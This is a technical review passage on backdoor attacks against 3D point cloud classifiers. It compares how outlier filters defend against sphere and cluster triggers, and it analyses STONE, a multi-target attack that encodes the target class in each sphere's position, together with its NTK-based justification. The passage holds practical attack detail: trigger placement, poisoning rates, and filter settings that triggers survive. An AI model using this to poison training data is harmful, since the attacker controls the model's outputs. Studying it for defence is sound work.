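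Li and colleagues found that PointBA-I withstood outlier removal, and Xiang and colleagues found the same for PCBA clusters whose density matched the object's. Later papers, however, describe such triggers as easy to remove. In September 2026, *Information Blackhole* repeated that preprocessing can weaken them.

Both sides can be right, because they used different filters. The ball should become easier to remove once the filter's $k$ exceeds the number of other points in it, and three tests on PointNet++ fit this explanation:

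| Test | Points in the ball | $k$ | Neighbours that must lie on the object | Filter used in | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ModelNet10 | about 30 | 20 | 0 | training | 97.5% → 91.2% |
| Feng and colleagues, ModelNet40 | about 31 | 40 | 10 | testing | 98.9% → about 76% |
| Gao and colleagues, ModelNet10 | about 10 | 30 | 21 | training | 100% → 17.2% |

Gao and colleagues' filter was especially likely to remove the ball, because it always deletes the 100 most isolated points of a cloud, ten times as many as the ball contains. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* varies $k$ from 2 to 65, and the success rate on DGCNN falls to 50.5% at $k=65$.

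Bian and colleagues make the clearest comparison, with one trigger, one network (DGCNN) and one dataset (ModelNet10). Their filter reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, but the rate stayed at 100% with DUP-Net, a defence by Zhou and colleagues that includes outlier removal. If they kept DUP-Net's usual setting of $k=2$, each trigger point could have had both of its neighbours inside the ball, which may be why outlier removal missed the trigger. Gao and colleagues report a success rate of only 14.4% with DUP-Net on PointNet++, but they seem to have combined DUP-Net's second stage with their own stricter filter.

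The filter that removed Bian and colleagues' trigger deletes any point with fewer than 50 others within a distance of 0.1. The trigger is a ball of only about 20 points, so the filter deletes it unless it is very close to the object. As described, though, the filter should also delete many objects. For example, if 1,024 points cover a surface of area 2, only about 16 of them lie within 0.1 of any given point, so the whole object would be deleted. Clean accuracy nevertheless stayed at 92.6%, so the filter actually used must have differed from the published description, perhaps by working on denser clouds.

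### Filtering in training or at test time

A filter that deletes the ball during training stops the network from learning the trigger, so the ball has no special effect even in unfiltered test clouds. Ning and colleagues used such a filter on KITTI, with $k=30$ and a limit of two standard deviations, and the attack's success rate on PointNet fell from 99.91% to 0.03%.

When the filter runs only at test time, the network has already learned the trigger, and a few remaining points can activate it. This probably helps explain why Feng and colleagues' filter stopped less than a quarter of the successful attacks. The position of their ball could also have helped it get past the filter. If a trigger point's ten neighbours on the object are only 0.15 away on average, its kNN distance is about 0.088, which is normal for many objects.

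Xiang and colleagues also filtered only the test clouds, with $k=2$, and even their unmatched sphere still worked on KITTI. Ning and colleagues changed both the number of neighbours and the stage at which the filter runs, so their result doesn't contradict this one or show which change mattered more.

Deleting the trigger during training leaves the false labels in place, which can reduce the classifier's accuracy. Gao and colleagues' filter reduced PointNet++'s accuracy on ModelNet10 from 93.2% to 84.4% when the data contained PointBA-I. The same filter lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points when the data contained their own trigger, which it doesn't remove. The larger drop probably occurred because 10% of the training set now consisted of ordinary objects labelled "table", with nothing to distinguish them from correctly labelled ones. Some of the remaining 17.2% success rate may have the same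 cause, with the network classifying objects as tables whether or not the ball is there.

The damage seems to shrink as the poisoning rate falls. In Ning and colleagues' test, with 5% poisoned data, accuracy on KITTI fell by 0.9 points. Filtering lowers accuracy only slightly in both papers, with a drop of 0.3 points in Ning and colleagues' experiment with their own trigger. A trainer can therefore use a large $k$ without losing much accuracy, but still has reason to look for false labels.

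Random changes to the training clouds are a much weaker defence than a filter. Feng and colleagues tried small rotations, scaling, shifts, noise and random deletion of up to 20% of the points, and PointBA-I's success rate never fell below 98.7%.

These filter tests all use PointBA-I's fixed-size sphere, although Ning and colleagues and Bian and colleagues say that PCBA is vulnerable too. The claim that density-matched clusters are also vulnerable is a prediction, though a reasonable one when $k$ is larger than the cluster. Testing it would require running matched clusters through filters with small and large $k$, first in training and then at test time.

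## Can one cluster design lead to several target classes?

In all of these comparisons, PointBA-I's ball corresponds to one target class. STONE, an attack by Shan and colleagues, assigns each of several target classes its own position for the ball, so the attacker can choose the output at test time by choosing where to put it. Their November 2025 preprint, revised that December, presents STONE as the first attack of its kind for point clouds. The idea comes from image backdoors, where attackers vary the intensity or pattern of one trigger. Shan and colleagues say the spectral trigger in *Invisible Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* also extends to several targets, but not as a black-box attack.

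### Why a sphere?

Shan and colleagues compared PointBA-I's sphere with four other triggers and found that only the sphere met all their requirements. A trigger must have explicit parameters that the attacker can vary, work on objects of any class, stay inconspicuous when the parameters change, and survive data augmentation.

Two of the rejected triggers show what the requirements exclude. Li and colleagues' rotation trigger has an obvious parameter, the angle, but a trainer who randomly rotates the training clouds makes different angles harder to distinguish. Gao and colleagues' local deformations have many settings and a random element, so it is difficult to produce two similar transformations. This helps hide the trigger, but it gives the attacker no simple way to encode a class.

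The sphere's resistance to augmentation is less certain than its pass mark implies, because random rotations somewhat weakened PointBA-I. *Information Blackhole* also includes inserted clusters among the triggers that augmentation or preprocessing can weaken.

The third requirement also rules out using the sphere's size to encode the target class, so every sphere in STONE has the same small radius and only the centre differs between target classes.

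### Where the spheres go

A greedy algorithm chooses the positions. It puts the first sphere at (0.95, 0.95, 0.95), in a corner of the cube around the object, then places each new sphere at the candidate position farthest from its nearest existing sphere. With four targets, the second sphere goes in the opposite corner, at (0.05, 0.05, 0.05), and the last two go at (0.05, 0.95, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.05, 0.5).

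The closest pairs are then about 1.01 apart. Four alternate corners of the same region would all be 1.27 apart, but the algorithm doesn't reach this arrangement because it never moves a sphere once it has placed it.

In a second design, each target has two spheres, one above the other. Shan and colleagues' algorithm gives each target its own horizontal position, so no two targets share a sphere. The network can therefore recognise the target from either sphere alone and never has to learn a combination. Shan and colleagues argue that pairs greatly increase the number of possible codes. In principle, 10 positions do give 45 different pairs, but only if targets can share spheres.

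The attacker fixes the total number of poisoned clouds and randomly assigns each one to a target. On ModelNet40, a total poisoning rate of 1% gives each target about 25 clouds on average, but one target could easily get 20 and another 30.

### Success with one to four targets

The abstract's "up to 100%" success rate is the top of a wide range. With four target classes and a total poisoning rate of 0.3%, the average success rate on PointNet was above 50% in the hardest setting and about 90% in the easiest. Success reached 100% on ShapeNetPart at a total poisoning rate of 3%, but came close to 100% on ModelNet40 only at about 4%.

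Shan and colleagues suggest that ShapeNetPart's part labels may help explain its higher success rates. This is doubtful, because a network that classifies whole objects doesn't use those labels.

They also varied the number of targets on PointNet, this time poisoning 1% of the training set for each target. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

| Targets | ModelNet40, one sphere | ModelNet40, two spheres | ShapeNetPart, one sphere | ShapeNetPart, two spheres |
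|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |

If the network confused the spheres, the attack success rate should fall as the number of spheres grows. With single spheres on ModelNet40, it falls by only 0.6 points, so at most 0.6% of the triggered clouds can have been assigned to another target's class. When the four targets shared a poisoned 1% of the training set, PointNet's success rate for individual targets fell as low as 90.5%. Adding targets seems to reduce success mainly because each target has fewer poisoned training samples.

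Poisoning hardly changes clean accuracy. With four single spheres, it falls from 87.9% to 87.8% on ModelNet40 and from 98.5% to 98.3% on ShapeNetPart. However, the published accuracies for one and two spheres are identical for one, two and three targets on all three datasets (ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart), which would be surprising for separately trained networks. Two rows of the DGCNN results are also identical, so some of the figures may be copying errors.

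The two-sphere design did better when few training samples were poisoned, especially on ModelNet40 at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Shan and colleagues attribute this to its more distinctive spatial pattern. But it also has twice as many trigger points, about 20 instead of 10, and they didn't test two spheres of five points each to separate the two explanations.

### Filters and rotations

On ShapeNetPart, Shan and colleagues also tried a filter that deletes a fixed number of the most isolated points from each cloud. They tested it with one to four target classes, again poisoning 1% of the training set for each class.

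| Neighbours used | Points deleted | Success, one sphere | Clean accuracy, one sphere | Success, two spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15.1–23.6% | 96.3–98.3% | 99.8–100% |
| 15 | 10 | 18.1–21.6% | 94.5–98.3% | 99.9–100% |
| 15 | 8 | 99.9–100% | 98.5–98.6% | 100% |

The last two rows differ so much because one sphere has only about 10 points. Deleting 10 can remove it completely, while deleting eight leaves at least two, which is evidently enough for a success rate close to 100%. The two-sphere design still works because at least half of its 20 points remain, but it might well fail against a filter that deleted 20 or more, such as the one Gao and colleagues used, which deletes 100.

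STONE's preprint includes no experiment with augmentation, although augmentation matters more here than for PointBA-I because the trigger's position now determines the target class. If the third coordinate is height, a half turn about the vertical axis through the cube's centre would move the sphere from (0.05, 0.95, 0.5) to (0.95, 0.05, 0.5), the position assigned to another class. If the trainer turned every cloud by a random angle, the network could distinguish these two triggers only by detecting which way the object faces, which is impossible for a round vase.

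### The neural tangent kernel argument

Shan and colleagues support the use of position with a theoretical argument based on the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The NTK measures how strongly training on one sample affects the prediction for another. For a network with one output $f$ and parameters $\theta_i$, it is

$$K(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{X}')=\sum_i \frac{\partial f(\mathbf{X})}{\partial\theta_i}\,\frac{\partial f(\mathbf{X}')}{\partial\theta_i}$$

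The value is large when the same parameters push both outputs in the same direction. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows in three lines how this governs training. Each training step moves the parameters along the gradient, so the output for any cloud $\mathbf{X}$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df(\mathbf{X})}{dt}=\frac{\eta}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\Delta_j\,K(\mathbf{X},\mathbf{X}_j)$$

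where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $H$ the number of training clouds and $\Delta_j$ the error that remains on cloud $j$. A training chair therefore has a strong effect on the prediction for a new chair if $K$ is large for the pair.

In an ordinary network, $K$ changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that it stays fixed in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The trained network then predicts by kernel regression, which computes each prediction from similarities to the training samples. If two triggers have almost no similarity under the kernel, samples with one trigger should hardly affect the prediction for the other.

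Shan and colleagues turn this into a weighted vote. For a triggered cloud, let $A$ be its total similarity to clean samples of the target class, $C$ its total similarity to all clean samples, and $B$ its total similarity to the poisoned samples. The score for the target is

$$\varphi=\frac{A+B}{C+B}$$

For example, with $A=1$, $C=10$ and $B=90$, the score is 0.91. If moving the sphere reduces $B$ to 9, the score falls to 0.53, and with $B=0.9$ it is only 0.17. Shan and colleagues assume that $A$ and $C$ stay about the same because the ball is small. They also assume that $B$ shrinks with the distance $d$ from the training position as

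$$B(d)\approx B(0)\,e^{-\gamma L^2 d^2}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity fades and $L$ limits how fast the network's features can change when the sphere moves. They conclude that the score falls towards $A/C$ as the sphere moves away.

### Does the argument hold?

The argument has gaps even if a fixed kernel describes the network well. $L$ is only an upper limit on how fast the features change, so the formula gives the fastest that similarity can fall. Similarity may fall more slowly or not at all. If the features didn't depend on the ball's position, the assumption would still hold, and the trigger would work everywhere. The proof also assumes that every poisoned sample has the same target, so it covers only backdoors with one target.

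Nor is the weighted vote the formula that NTK theory gives. It also appears in *SCALE-UP* (2023), a paper on detecting image backdoors. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves that a sufficiently wide network trained with squared error makes the prediction

$$f(\mathbf{X})=K(\mathbf{X},\mathcal{X})\,K(\mathcal{X},\mathcal{X})^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the training set and $\mathbf{y}$ its labels, assuming that the output starts at zero. The inverse matrix corrects for similarities among the training samples, so the network can fit a few unusual labels exactly. In a plain vote, 25 poisoned ModelNet40 clouds would need to be about 370 times as similar to the triggered cloud as the average clean one to get more than half of the weight.

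Finally, Shan and colleagues replace the true NTK with a radial basis function, a kernel that falls quickly as the distance between two samples' features grows. Rapid decay is a property of this substitute, and showing it for the real NTK needs separate evidence. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) compares the NTK with the Laplace kernel, which also fades with distance, on a toy problem where each class is a long row of points and a single poisoned point is added. The trigger changed the prediction for every point in the attacked row under the NTK, but for only one point under the Laplace kernel. This doesn't refute STONE's argument, because the distances in the toy problem are between inputs rather than features.

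### Real networks are not infinitely wide

Jacot and colleagues found that networks only 50 units wide agreed well with the theory, but their task had four training points on a circle. In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested whether a network's gradients stay nearly constant as its parameters move, as they do in the infinite-width limit. The networks failed this test at every width they tried, up to 10 million units in a two-layer network with only 16 training samples. PointNet's final pooling layer has 1,024 channels, far fewer than the largest width they tested.

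The kernel-regression result also assumes plain gradient descent on squared error. Shan and colleagues instead trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each parameter, and they describe the usual loss as cross-entropy. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that large learning rates and weight decay break the match between finite and infinite networks.

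Hayase and Oh ran the closest test for backdoors. They used different kernels to design 10 poisoned images, then trained an ordinary image network on them. Images designed with the kernel of an already trained network gave a 72.1% success rate. The infinite-width kernel gave 23.1%, hardly better than the 21.3% from 10 ordinary poisoned images, and the kernel of an untrained network gave 11.3%. A kernel can thus be a useful model of backdoor training, but the fixed kernel from the theory modeled it poorly.

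A fixed kernel also leaves out much of what makes cluster triggers easy to learn in a max-pooling network, where training strengthens the features at the cluster's location. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes such changes in internal representations as typical of networks far from the infinite limit. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can still define features that evolve in that limit, even though individual units barely change. The experiment in which success fell as the sphere moved away from its training position is better support for STONE.

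### How close together could the spheres be?

In that experiment, success had dropped to 5% at a distance of 0.26 by the published figures, or 0.35 if the coordinates are right. Shan and colleagues treat this distance as the minimum separation between two triggers. But the network had been trained on only one position, so its training data didn't show where the sphere should stop working. Training on two nearby spheres with different labels would penalize confusing them, so the network might separate them at shorter distances.

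The tests with several targets don't settle this either, because even the closest spheres were about three times as far apart as the more cautious estimate. An experiment could measure the interference directly by placing two spheres 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 apart and counting how often each produces the other's class.

If spheres must be at least 0.35 apart, a regular grid with three positions along each edge would hold 27 of them, spaced 0.45 apart. If the minimum is 0.26, a grid with four positions along each edge would hold 64, more than ModelNet40's 40 classes. Some of these positions would lie inside or on the object, where the trigger may be harder for a network to learn. Shan and colleagues tested no more than four targets.

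The limit on poisoned data may restrict the number of targets before the available space does. At 1% per target, the 10% limit that Shan and colleagues assume allows fewer than ten targets. At 0.25% per target, where PointNet's individual success rates on ModelNet40 were at least 90.5%, the same limit would allow almost 40.
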